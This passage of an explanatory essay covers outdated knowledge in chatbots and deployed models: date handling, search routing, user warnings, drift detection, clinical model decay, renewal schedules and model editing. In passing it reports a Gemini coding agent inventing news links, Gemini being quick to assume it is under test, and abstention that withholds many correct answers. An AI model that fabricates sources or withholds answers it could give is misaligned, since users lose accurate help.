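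Suppose the chance that the United States would capture a particular president in the 16 months after the cutoff was 1%, and that people are 1,000 times as likely to ask why it happened if it did. The odds that it happened are then

(0.01 / 0.99) × 1,000 ≈ 10 to 1

or about 91%. If the chance beforehand was one in a million, the same question would raise it to only about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a surprising claim about politics deserves a search, while a claim that the Moon has split in two deserves more suspicion.

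A model can also make the opposite error and accept any claim about the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small model to use a stated year, and it repeated the year correctly for 94.6% of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. It would therefore accept 2223 as readily as 2026. A developer who only trains a model to accept the user's date may replace Gemini 3's error with this one. The system clock is better evidence of the date than a user's statement. For a particular event, search results are better evidence than either.

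Users have reported that Gemini models sometimes treat current dates as fiction. In the newsletter post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the writer asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit an article about recent events in AI, and the summary of the model's reasoning called the article "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". The writer also thinks the model is too quick to assume it is being tested. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, an older model apologised for treating 2025 as the future and then placed April 2025 about a year ahead. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* reports that a coding agent invented links to news sources, while Google's ordinary chatbot supplied real ones.

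These are anecdotes that users chose to post, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. If it does occur, search may not fix it, because a model that treats the date as fictional could also treat real search results as part of the fiction.

### How developers supply the date

Many developers add the date automatically through a chat template, the code that arranges a conversation into the text a model processes. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) examined templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI that insert the current date before the user's message. Llama 3.2's template also states the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model can compare the two dates. The IBM and Mistral templates add the date only if the application's developer hasn't written a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A developer who writes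 one can therefore remove the date without noticing.

Telling a model the date doesn't fully change what it treats as the present. When van Adrichem and colleagues told their small model that the year was 2041, it gave 2041 when asked, but its verb tenses still implied 2024. Across all 351 years tested, its tenses matched the stated year only 1.7% of the time. A larger model, Qwen3.5 27B, always gave the stated year when asked, but its tenses matched in only 53% of cases. Verb tense isn't a test of factual answers, but these results suggest that a model can give the stated year when asked and still use tenses that imply a different one.

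Adding a date can also change a model's answers to questions that don't depend on it. Zahran and colleagues ran six models on four benchmarks of such questions and changed only the date in the template. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Most of the switches cancelled out, so total scores typically moved by only about two points. Changing how many questions the computer processed at once had an effect of similar size. Researchers who want repeatable tests should fix the date and record it, but none of the eleven evaluation programs and leaderboards the study examined fixes it by default. These findings are no reason to leave the date out of a chatbot.

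### Models that know of a change but give the old answer

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) used this reform to test whether models apply a change they have learned. They first asked 67 models about old addresses in questions that mentioned the reform. Twenty gave the new province often enough to count as knowing about the reform. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases.

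The researchers then tried several ways of supplying the date, using 80 old addresses that didn't name the province.

| How the model got the date | Result |
|---|---|
| "Today is" plus the date in the system prompt, no reasoning before the answer | 10 of 12 models gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers |
| A date tool that the model could call, no reasoning | Five of six models never called it; the sixth called it for 29% of questions and still gave the old province |
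| The result of a date tool already in the conversation, no reasoning | 69–99% of answers gave only the old province |
| "As of" plus the month at the start of the question, with reasoning | Seven of eight models never gave only the old province |

The models that never called the date tool failed because they didn't learn the date. When the date was in the system prompt or a tool result, the models had both the date and the new fact, so their failure was in judging whether the answer had changed. A date in the question is part of what the user wants to know, rather than one line among many in the system prompt. For three Claude models, the word "currently" in the question worked about as well as a date.

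Some of the old answers are defensible, since a user who gives an address with an abolished district may want the old map. When given a ward's new name instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named the new province first in 85–93% of answers. DeepSeek's model still gave only the old province for 82% of names that had also existed before the reform. The comparison of date positions was not planned in advance, and each setting was run only once.

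A developer could have a program add "as of" and the date to every question, but this can make a model report changes that never happened. Some wards belonged to provinces that kept their names in the reform, so the old province name was still correct. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 assigned some of these wards to a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on them fell by 18 to 28 points.

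### Deciding when to search

Searching on every question would avoid many of these errors, but it costs money and makes users wait. The Tow Center reports that chatbots therefore use automatic routing, which uses signals in the question and its context to determine whether to search. The companies don't disclose how the routing works.

The constant-rate model gives a simple rule. If a fact changes at rate λ and the model's knowledge of it has age a, a search is worthwhile when

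1 − exp(−λa) > cost of a search / harm of an outdated answer

If an outdated answer is 100 times as bad as having to run a search, the model should search once the chance that the answer has changed reaches 1%. For an office that changes hands on average 0.3 times a year, that happens 12 days after the model's training data ends. For the location of a capital city, at 0.001 changes a year, it takes ten years. This rule assumes that a search finds the right answer, which it may not if the pages are out of date. The model should also assume a higher rate of change when the question suggests that something has changed.

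In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested how well commercial models make this choice. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training, and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90–92% of the news questions and only 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched for only 39 of the news questions (20%), although it got 38 of those right. It often chose "not enough information" when it could have searched. The researchers had told Mistral Small to search only for current information or obscure facts, but a bug in their program meant GPT-5 mini didn't receive that instruction, so the comparison between these two models isn't quite fair.

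About 58% of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". The study scores a model by the share of questions for which it searched and answered correctly, minus the share for which it wrongly failed to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 without one. Models are therefore less likely to search when a user asks "Who runs the central bank?" than when the user adds "now", though the user wants the same answer in both cases. Even when every question required current information, the models in *Look It Up* (2025) searched only 87.5% to 93.9% of the time.

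Developers make very different choices about ordinary questions. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. Whenever a model chose to search, they also collected its answer to the same prompt with search turned off. A language model rated the factual accuracy of both sets of answers out of 5.

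| Model | Prompts with a search, out of 1,000 | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Claude's searches didn't improve accuracy on average, perhaps because many of these prompts didn't need a search. The ratings are rough, since the judge's scores were within one point of the human raters' scores only 67–77% of the time.

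The researchers also separated the effect of developers' instructions from that of the model, using instructions for OpenAI models that outsiders had extracted and published. o4-mini searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's, which was still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat itself. Developers can adjust how often a model searches by rewriting its instructions, but much of its behaviour comes from training.

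Too much searching can also make answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved answers to answerable questions but made models less likely to decline unanswerable ones, such as those with a false premise. The problem was worst with reasoning models, noisy search results and long conversations.

### Answering as of an earlier date

Some questions require a model to set aside what it knows about later events. For example, an investor who tests a model's stock forecasts on past data needs forecasts that don't draw on the prices that followed. The model still has to compare dates, but it does so to leave out newer facts instead of to allow for missing ones.

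*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on four such tasks. In one, the model was asked to assume a date shortly before an unpredictable event and say exactly when the event happened. The correct response was to decline. The researchers counted a correct date as leakage, meaning the use of knowledge from after the assumed date, and included only events that the model could date under normal conditions.

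| Model | Gap between assumed date and event | Plain prompt | Told not to use later information | Asked to check its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 days | 67% | 38% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 1 year | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 days | 60% | 27% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 year | 28% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 days | 97% | 98% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 year | 86% | 72% | 4% |

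Leakage was higher when the assumed date was close to the event. Liu and colleagues suggest that models rely on which dates and events tend to appear together, and are imprecise about the order of those close together in time. Errors in the questions may also contribute. One printed example asks the model to assume it is 28 January 2012 and say when the *Costa Concordia* ran aground, but the ship had already run aground on 13 January.

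Low leakage doesn't prove that a model is reasoning from earlier facts. In the stock task, a forecast counted as leakage if it came within 3% of the real price. An instruction to ignore later information cut GPT-4o's leakage from 87% to 7%, but the average difference between its forecasts and those of human analysts rose from $72 to $491.

When prompted to answer as of an earlier date, models are especially bad at ignoring the consequences of later events. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), prompts gave three models an invented, earlier knowledge cutoff. The models changed their answers as intended for about 82.5% of direct questions, such as who was president, but for only 19.2% of questions that depended on a later event indirectly. With a 2018 cutoff, for example, a model should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came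 after the cutoff. Two reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions, at 48% to 72%.

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate a simulated cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their years before answering. On indirect questions, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's success rate from 39% to 59%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 25%, possibly because it brought later facts into the answer. A similar prompt might help a chatbot allow for the time since its real cutoff, but the study didn't test that.

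Instructions can also change what a model says it knows without changing the knowledge it uses to answer. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, GPT-5 answered questions about past economic data. When the researchers told it to answer as of the previous month, the share of outcomes it claimed to already know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy stayed at about 75%.

### Forms of warning

If a chatbot can't check whether a fact has changed, it can warn the user in several ways.

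| Form | What the user learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Any answer may be out of date | Doesn't single out the risky answers |
| "As of" date on each claim | When the information was current | The user has to judge whether it has changed since |
| Stated expiry | When to check again | Misses unexpected changes, and few facts have a known end date |
| Abstention | The chatbot can't answer reliably | Withholds many answers that are still correct |
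| Search before answering | The current answer, with a dated source | Costs time and money, and may find an outdated page |

An "as of" date helps only if the rest of the reply allows for what may have happened since. Perplexity's reply about Maduro correctly gave late 2025 as the date of its information, but still described the user's premise as wrong.

Abstention works only as well as the model's judgement of what it knows. In the test on economic data, GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of all 231 facts from after the end of its measured knowledge, as a user would want. But it also disclaimed knowledge of 46% of 1,109 earlier facts, and then chose the right value for 75% of those. A chatbot that declined to answer whenever it disclaimed knowledge would have withheld about 380 correct answers about the earlier facts.

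The wording of a reply matters as much as the form of the warning. For example, a user might ask in December 2026 why the finance minister resigned last week, when the chatbot can't search and its training data end in June. A poor reply would be: "The finance minister has not resigned. Reports of a resignation are probably misinformation. Please note that my information may be out of date." The last sentence is true, but it contradicts the confident denial before it.

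A better reply would be: "I can't look up last week's news. My information ends in June 2026, when Ana Ruiz was finance minister, and she may have resigned since then. The ministry's website or a national newspaper should have the reasons." Here the chatbot separates what it knew in June from what it can't know, and it doesn't deny the resignation or invent a reason for it. If the chatbot can search, it should do that first and give the date of the report it finds.

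Such detail would be tiresome on every answer. If two answers in every 100 are out of date, a disclaimer on all 100 is unnecessary 98 times, and people tend to stop reading warnings they rarely need. If the chatbot instead warned only on the 15 answers about things that change, and these included both outdated ones, about one warning in eight would be justified, rather than one in 50. But users may take the absence of a warning as a guarantee, so an outdated answer among the other 85 would be more likely to mislead them.

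No published user study appears to have compared these forms of warning for outdated answers. An experiment could give people a mix of current and outdated answers, vary the warning, and record which answers they checked. A useful warning would make people check the outdated answers more often without making them check everything. The experiment would have to run for several weeks to find out whether people started to ignore the warning.

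## Monitoring references and deciding when to renew them

A warning protects one user on one occasion, but the outdated reference stays in the system. The operator, such as a border agency, a hospital or an AI company, has to notice that references have aged and decide when replacing them is worth the cost. Okunola notes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that American and European regulators encourage hospitals to monitor their AI systems but don't specify how.

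### What an operator can watch

The most direct method is to label a fresh random sample of cases and count the system's errors. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this for software that clears normal X-rays without a radiologist. Radiologists would read a random selection of the images the software called normal. Estimating an error rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 labels.

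Labels often arrive late. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation. Staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but confirming a diagnosis took two to eight weeks.

Inputs and scores are available immediately, so an operator can compare recent ones with older ones using a two-sample test, which estimates how likely two sets of data would be to differ this much if nothing had changed. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a model to predict death in hospital within two weeks and tested whether the distribution of its outputs had shifted. The test detected shifts when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and these shifts coincided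 with lower accuracy for some groups of patients. It found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. A long comparison period can also average away a short disturbance. The test found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but a moving 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Sometimes counting how often an algorithm runs is enough to reveal an outdated reference. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 image-analysis algorithms. The weekly number of runs fell to zero for two of them. In one case, the scanner's label for a type of scan had changed, and the program that sends scans to the algorithm still looked for the old label. An error rate would not have revealed this, because the algorithm was producing no results to check.

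### How ADWIN detects a change

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) is a widely used drift detector. It takes a stream of results, usually 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, and works as follows:

1. Add the newest result to a window of past results.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, trying many different splits.
3. Compare the average error in the two parts.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold ε at any split, report a change and discard the older results.
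5. Otherwise, keep the whole window, which grows as long as nothing changes.

The threshold, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives it, is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m))

Here n is the number of results in the window, and a smaller δ (delta) means fewer false alarms. If the two parts contain n₁ and n₂ results, m is n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂). This is half their harmonic mean, although descriptions of ADWIN often call it the harmonic mean.

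With δ at 0.05 and 500 results in each part, ε is 0.15, so an error rate of 5% would have to rise above 20% to set off an alarm. With 5,000 in each part, a rise of 5.2 points is enough. Changes in rare errors take far more data to detect. To detect a rise in a border gate's false non-match rate from 0.5% to 2%, ADWIN would need about 72,000 genuine comparisons on each side of the change. Versions that account for the variance of the errors need fewer.

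ADWIN can also detect slow change. According to *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), the window grows to a length roughly proportional to b^(−2/3), where b is the most the error rate can change from one result to the next. If the change is eight times slower, the window becomes about four times as long, and the error rate changes about half as much within it. The detector therefore takes longer to react to a slow change, but the error rate has moved less by the time it does.

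### A change that leaves the inputs alone

Suppose users ask a chatbot who the health minister is, in the same words and equally often every week. A new minister takes office on 1 July, but the chatbot keeps naming the old one. The operator has 500 results from before 1 July and runs ADWIN on four streams.

| What ADWIN monitors | Average before 1 July | Average after 1 July | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
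| Share of questions with the word "current" | 10% | 10% | None |
| The model's confidence | 93% | 93% | None |
| Errors, marked with the old answer key | 2% | 2% | None |
| Errors, marked with current answers | 2% | 100% | After six new answers |

A two-sample test on the questions would also detect nothing, because only the correct answer has changed. The third row describes the most misleading case, because the operator is checking labelled answers and still sees nothing wrong.

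Even current labels may not help if the operator uses them to track the error rate across all traffic. If only one question in 100 is about the minister, the overall error rate rises from 2% to about 3%, and ADWIN would need about 180,000 labelled answers on each side of the change to detect it.

An operator can check for outdated answers with a small set of test questions whose answers are known to have changed. Each item includes the old answer, the new one and the date of the change. The operator runs the questions through the whole system, including its search tool, and records whether each reply is current, superseded or never correct. If the system gives no outdated answers to 60 such questions, the operator can be 95% confident that it would give them for fewer than about 5% of similar changes. The set doesn't measure the overall error rate, because the answer to every question in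 it has changed. It also covers only changes that somebody has noticed, so the operator has to keep adding new ones.

### Clinical systems that decayed in use

Kopanitsa's four systems ran for 18 to 24 months with the same parameters, inputs and decision thresholds. The table shows their AUROC, which measures how well they ranked patients by risk. It also shows their calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

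| System | AUROC before use | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before use | Slope in first 6 months | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, AUROC fell by only 0.01 for the first two systems, but their calibration had already clearly worsened. If the deterioration system's slope and intercept come from a single fit, a predicted risk of 60% after month 6 meant an actual risk of about 48%. Doctors act when a risk passes a threshold, so this error matters even if the system still ranks patients well. Yet *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 models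 in clinical use, found that developers had assessed calibration for only 32% of them during development and internal validation.

Calibration was worse when more inputs were missing or arrived late, but it had little connection with changes in the patients' demographics. These correlations need confirmation because they come from one organisation, in a single-author study of unnamed systems. If they hold, retraining may be the wrong remedy, just as re-enrolling travellers wouldn't fix poor lighting at an iris gate. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises hospitals to find the cause before they retrain.

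A second field study compared a deployed model with its updated version. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, released a sepsis model in 2018 and a new version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the old version's alerts were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the new version's.

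The update clearly helped, but we can't attribute all of the improvement to newer data, because Epic also switched to a different type of model and each site fine-tuned it on its own patients. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the 2018 version.

### Deriving a renewal interval

An operator who can't detect every change can renew on a schedule. Suppose each renewal costs C and takes place every T years, so renewal costs C/T a year. If items change at a constant rate λ, the stale share is about λa at age a, as long as it is small. It climbs from zero to λT between renewals and averages λT/2. If a completely stale store would cost L a year, then

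yearly cost ≈ C/T + LλT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −C/T² + Lλ/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2C/(Lλ))

With invented values of C = 100,000, L = 1,000,000 and λ = 0.2 a year, T is one year. Renewal and staleness then cost about 100,000 each. Cho and Garcia-Molina, who studied how web crawlers should refresh their copies of pages, give the exact average share of valid items:

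average validity = (1 − exp(−λT)) / (λT)

Validity is about 91% in the example, assuming the operator renews every item at regular intervals. If the operator instead picked items to renew at random, at the same average rate, validity would be 1/(1 + λT), or 83%.

The exact formula gives a best interval of about 13 months instead of 12. The difference hardly matters because the cost curve is flat near its lowest point. Renewing every six months or every two years would cost about 250,000 a year instead of 200,000. An operator who misjudges λ by a factor of four gets the interval wrong by a factor of two, and so pays only about 25% too much. The exact formula also shows that no schedule is worthwhile if one renewal costs L/λ or more, which is 5 million in this example.

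Renewal rarely makes everything current. If a language model's training data are already three months old at release, staleness costs an extra Lλ/4, or about 50,000 a year. The extra cost is the same for every schedule, so it doesn't change the best renewal interval.

Renewing faster-changing items more often doesn't always keep more of the stored copies current, as Cho and Garcia-Molina also found. Suppose a crawler can make two visits a year, and one page changes once a year while another changes 50 times. If both visits go to the slow page, its copy is current 79% of the time, for an average of 39% across the two pages. One visit to each gives an average of 33%, and two visits to the fast page give 2%. It is better to look up a page that changes this often when a user asks about it than to store a copy.

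### Where the constant rate fails

Many changes come in bursts. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites evidence that most web pages change during American working hours rather than at a constant rate. Elections and legal reforms have known dates, so an operator should renew references soon after them rather than on a fixed anniversary. Some sources send a signal when they change, but *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) warns against assuming that these signals are always reliable.

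A hospital simulation shows how uneven the results can be. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replayed five years of visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. Their model predicted how many patients would need a bed each day. The average was about 38.

| Retraining interval | Average daily error, in beds |
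|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.6 |
| 1 month | 2.7 |
| 3 months | 3.7 |
| 6 months | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 4.1 |
| 2 years | 3.9 |
| 3 years | 5.9 |
| Never | 7.7 |

Monthly retraining was about as good as weekly retraining and used a quarter of the computation. Most of the increase in error came after January 2022, when COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia, so the error didn't grow steadily with the interval as the formula implies. Without any retraining after the first year of data, the model's AUROC fell only from 0.85 in 2019 to 0.80 in 2024, while its error rose from 2.7 to 10.6 beds. In another simulation, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every three months gave no higher AUROC than every six.

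Scheduled renewal works best when a drop in performance can also trigger an early renewal. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* found that software for predicting antibiotic resistance lost accuracy within 6 to 12 months, and suggests retraining twice a year. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* sets out a protocol in which the laboratory retrains a similar tool every six months, and immediately if accuracy or any of three related measures falls below a set target. The new version replaces the old one only if it does at least as well on recent cases that weren't used to train it.

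That last check matters because newer data can make a model worse. I.M. Matters (2023), a publication of the American College of Physicians, reported on simulations in which models did worse than the originals when trained on records from hospitals that already used prediction models. If doctors act on a warning and save the patient, the record shows a high-risk patient who survived, and the next model may learn that such patients are safe.

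### Renewing face templates

The rejection rate rises increasingly fast as a stored face photo ages, so the renewal formula needs a different cost term. If the yearly cost of staleness is ka² for a photo of age a, and each photo is renewed every T years at cost C, the average yearly cost of staleness is kT²/3 and the best interval is the cube root of 3C/(2k). A lower renewal cost then shortens the best interval less than it would if the cost of staleness grew at a constant rate.

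Most identity documents have a fixed lifetime, often ten years for adults and five for children, so even people whom the gates have stopped recognising eventually get a new photo. But the lifetime is the same however fast a person ages, so some people replace a photo that still works while others are rejected for years.

In supervised re-enrolment, an officer checks the person's identity by other means and takes a new photo. This works however much the face has changed, but it requires staff time and usually a visit. An agency can limit both by inviting only people whose match scores have been falling or whom the gates have repeatedly rejected.

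Automatic updating takes almost no extra work. Whenever a new sample matches well enough, the program adds it to the stored template or replaces the template with it. A phone that scans its owner's face every day can keep up with slow ageing this way, because the face changes very little from one day to the next.

This method is weak because the program relies on its own decision about who is in front of the camera. Suppose a stranger scores just above the threshold and gets in, and the program adds the stranger's sample to the template. The template now partly describes the stranger, so a second attempt that might otherwise have failed scores higher and may add another of the stranger's samples. If the program replaces old samples, the owner may eventually be locked out. If it keeps them all, a stranger has more templates to match, and ten templates can raise the false match rate up to about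 tenfold.

A stricter threshold for updates than for entry reduces this risk but excludes more of the people who need a new template. Suppose same-person scores start 2.8 standard deviations above the entry threshold, and the program updates only from scores at least one standard deviation above it. Someone whose scores fall by 0.143 standard deviations a year, the average in the Pinellas police photos, can go about 12.6 years between visits and still get an update. Someone whose scores fall by 0.26 a year can go only about seven years. After that, the program no longer updates the template, and within another four years the person's typical score falls below the entry threshold too. The accepted samples show no problem throughout, as in the iris log that recorded no failures.

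Both problems shrink if the program updates the stored reference only after separate proof of identity, such as a passcode. A stranger who happens to match then can't alter the reference, and an owner whom the camera has rejected can still supply a new sample.

### Renewing a model's knowledge

A developer can update a language model by retraining it from scratch, continuing to pretrain it on newer text, or editing individual facts. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared the first two methods using 114 releases of Common Crawl from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the first release, then updated it on each later release in turn. They also trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart.

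New training can overwrite what a model learned before, which researchers call forgetting. The usual remedy, replay, mixes old text into each update. The table shows perplexity relative to a model trained from scratch on all releases up to July 2024, so lower figures are better.

| Method | Text older than the update | Text from the same month | Text newer than the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates with new text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
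| Updates with half new and half old text | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Updates with an equal share from every month so far | −0.3% | +5.1% | +18.1% |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

In the two replay rows, the researchers also shrank the updates to the model's parameters over the years. The half-and-half mixture almost eliminated forgetting and kept the model more current than retraining every two years, while using 2.6 times less computation in total.

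Replay can also preserve knowledge that a developer wants to replace. On documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, half-and-half updates left perplexity for the version current at each update 7.3% above the comparison model, while updates with new text only left it 0.2% below. Much of the replayed text was older than the library. On questions about mathematics, where old pages remain useful, perplexity was 1.9% below the comparison model with half-and-half updates and 3.0% above it with new text only. Retraining from scratch still did best on general ability tests, averaging 50.6%, compared with 49.3% for the half-and-half method.

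These figures measure how well the models predict text. Li and colleagues found accuracy tests too noisy at this scale, so the study doesn't show how often an updated model names the new office-holder instead of the old one.

When updates cost less, it makes sense to run them more often. Each monthly update used about 2.9 billion tokens, roughly one seventy-fifth of the 220 billion used for the last model trained from scratch. If computing were the only cost, the square-root formula would shorten the best interval between updates by a factor of nearly nine. But developers also have to turn each updated model into a chatbot again and test it, which costs about the same however small the update.

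Editing avoids most of the training. In a common approach, the editor treats one of the network's layers as a lookup table. The layer multiplies a list of numbers k, which represents something like "the prime minister of Britain", by a matrix of parameters W, and the result leads the model to a name. The editor calculates the result v that would lead to the new name and changes the matrix to

W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

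Multiplying this new matrix by k gives exactly v. For any other input q, the result shifts by the same correction multiplied by kᵀq/(kᵀk), which measures how much q overlaps with k. An unrelated fact with an overlap of 0.02 receives 2% of the correction. But if 2,500 edits each shift it by that much in random directions, the combined shift is about as large as one full correction (0.02 × √2,500 = 1). Practical editing methods reduce these overlaps, but edits can still interfere with each other.

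An edit also changes less than it should. After an edit to the prime minister's name, the model may still give the old answer when asked who leads the governing party or lives at 10 Downing Street. Somebody also has to know that a fact has changed before they can edit it, whereas continued pretraining picks up changes nobody has listed. Editing therefore suits a few urgent corrections, and search is usually better for facts that change often.

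### Which preferences to collect again

Asking raters to repeat every old comparison would be expensive, and much of the disagreement with their first answers would be noise. A developer can estimate the amount of real change first by repeating some comparisons within days and others after a year. If people disagree with themselves at a rate d₀ within days and d₁ after a year, and a share p of their preferences has reversed, then

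d₁ = d₀(1 − p) + (1 − d₀)p

which gives p = (d₁ − d₀)/(1 − 2d₀). With disagreement of 20% within days and 26% after a year, about 10% of preferences have reversed. The developer needs enough repeats to measure this. With 200 comparisons in each group, a difference of six points could easily be chance, but with 2,000 it would be clear.

The developer can calculate p for each subject and collect new labels where it is high. Relabeling near ties is least useful, since people reverse those choices anyway and either response would satisfy them. If p is low for every subject but users like the chatbot's answers less than the reward model predicts, the policy has probably moved away from the responses in the old comparisons. The developer should then collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, particularly kinds that are rare in the old data, because reweighting can't help with those.

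Some of the new labels should come from people who haven't used the chatbot, to help show whether it has shaped its users' taste. The comparison is imperfect, because people who already liked its style may be more likely to keep using it. Some users set instructions as safeguards, as Alice did when she asked for help with healthy eating. The assistant should ask her directly whether she still wants that help, at a time when she isn't trying to order fast food.
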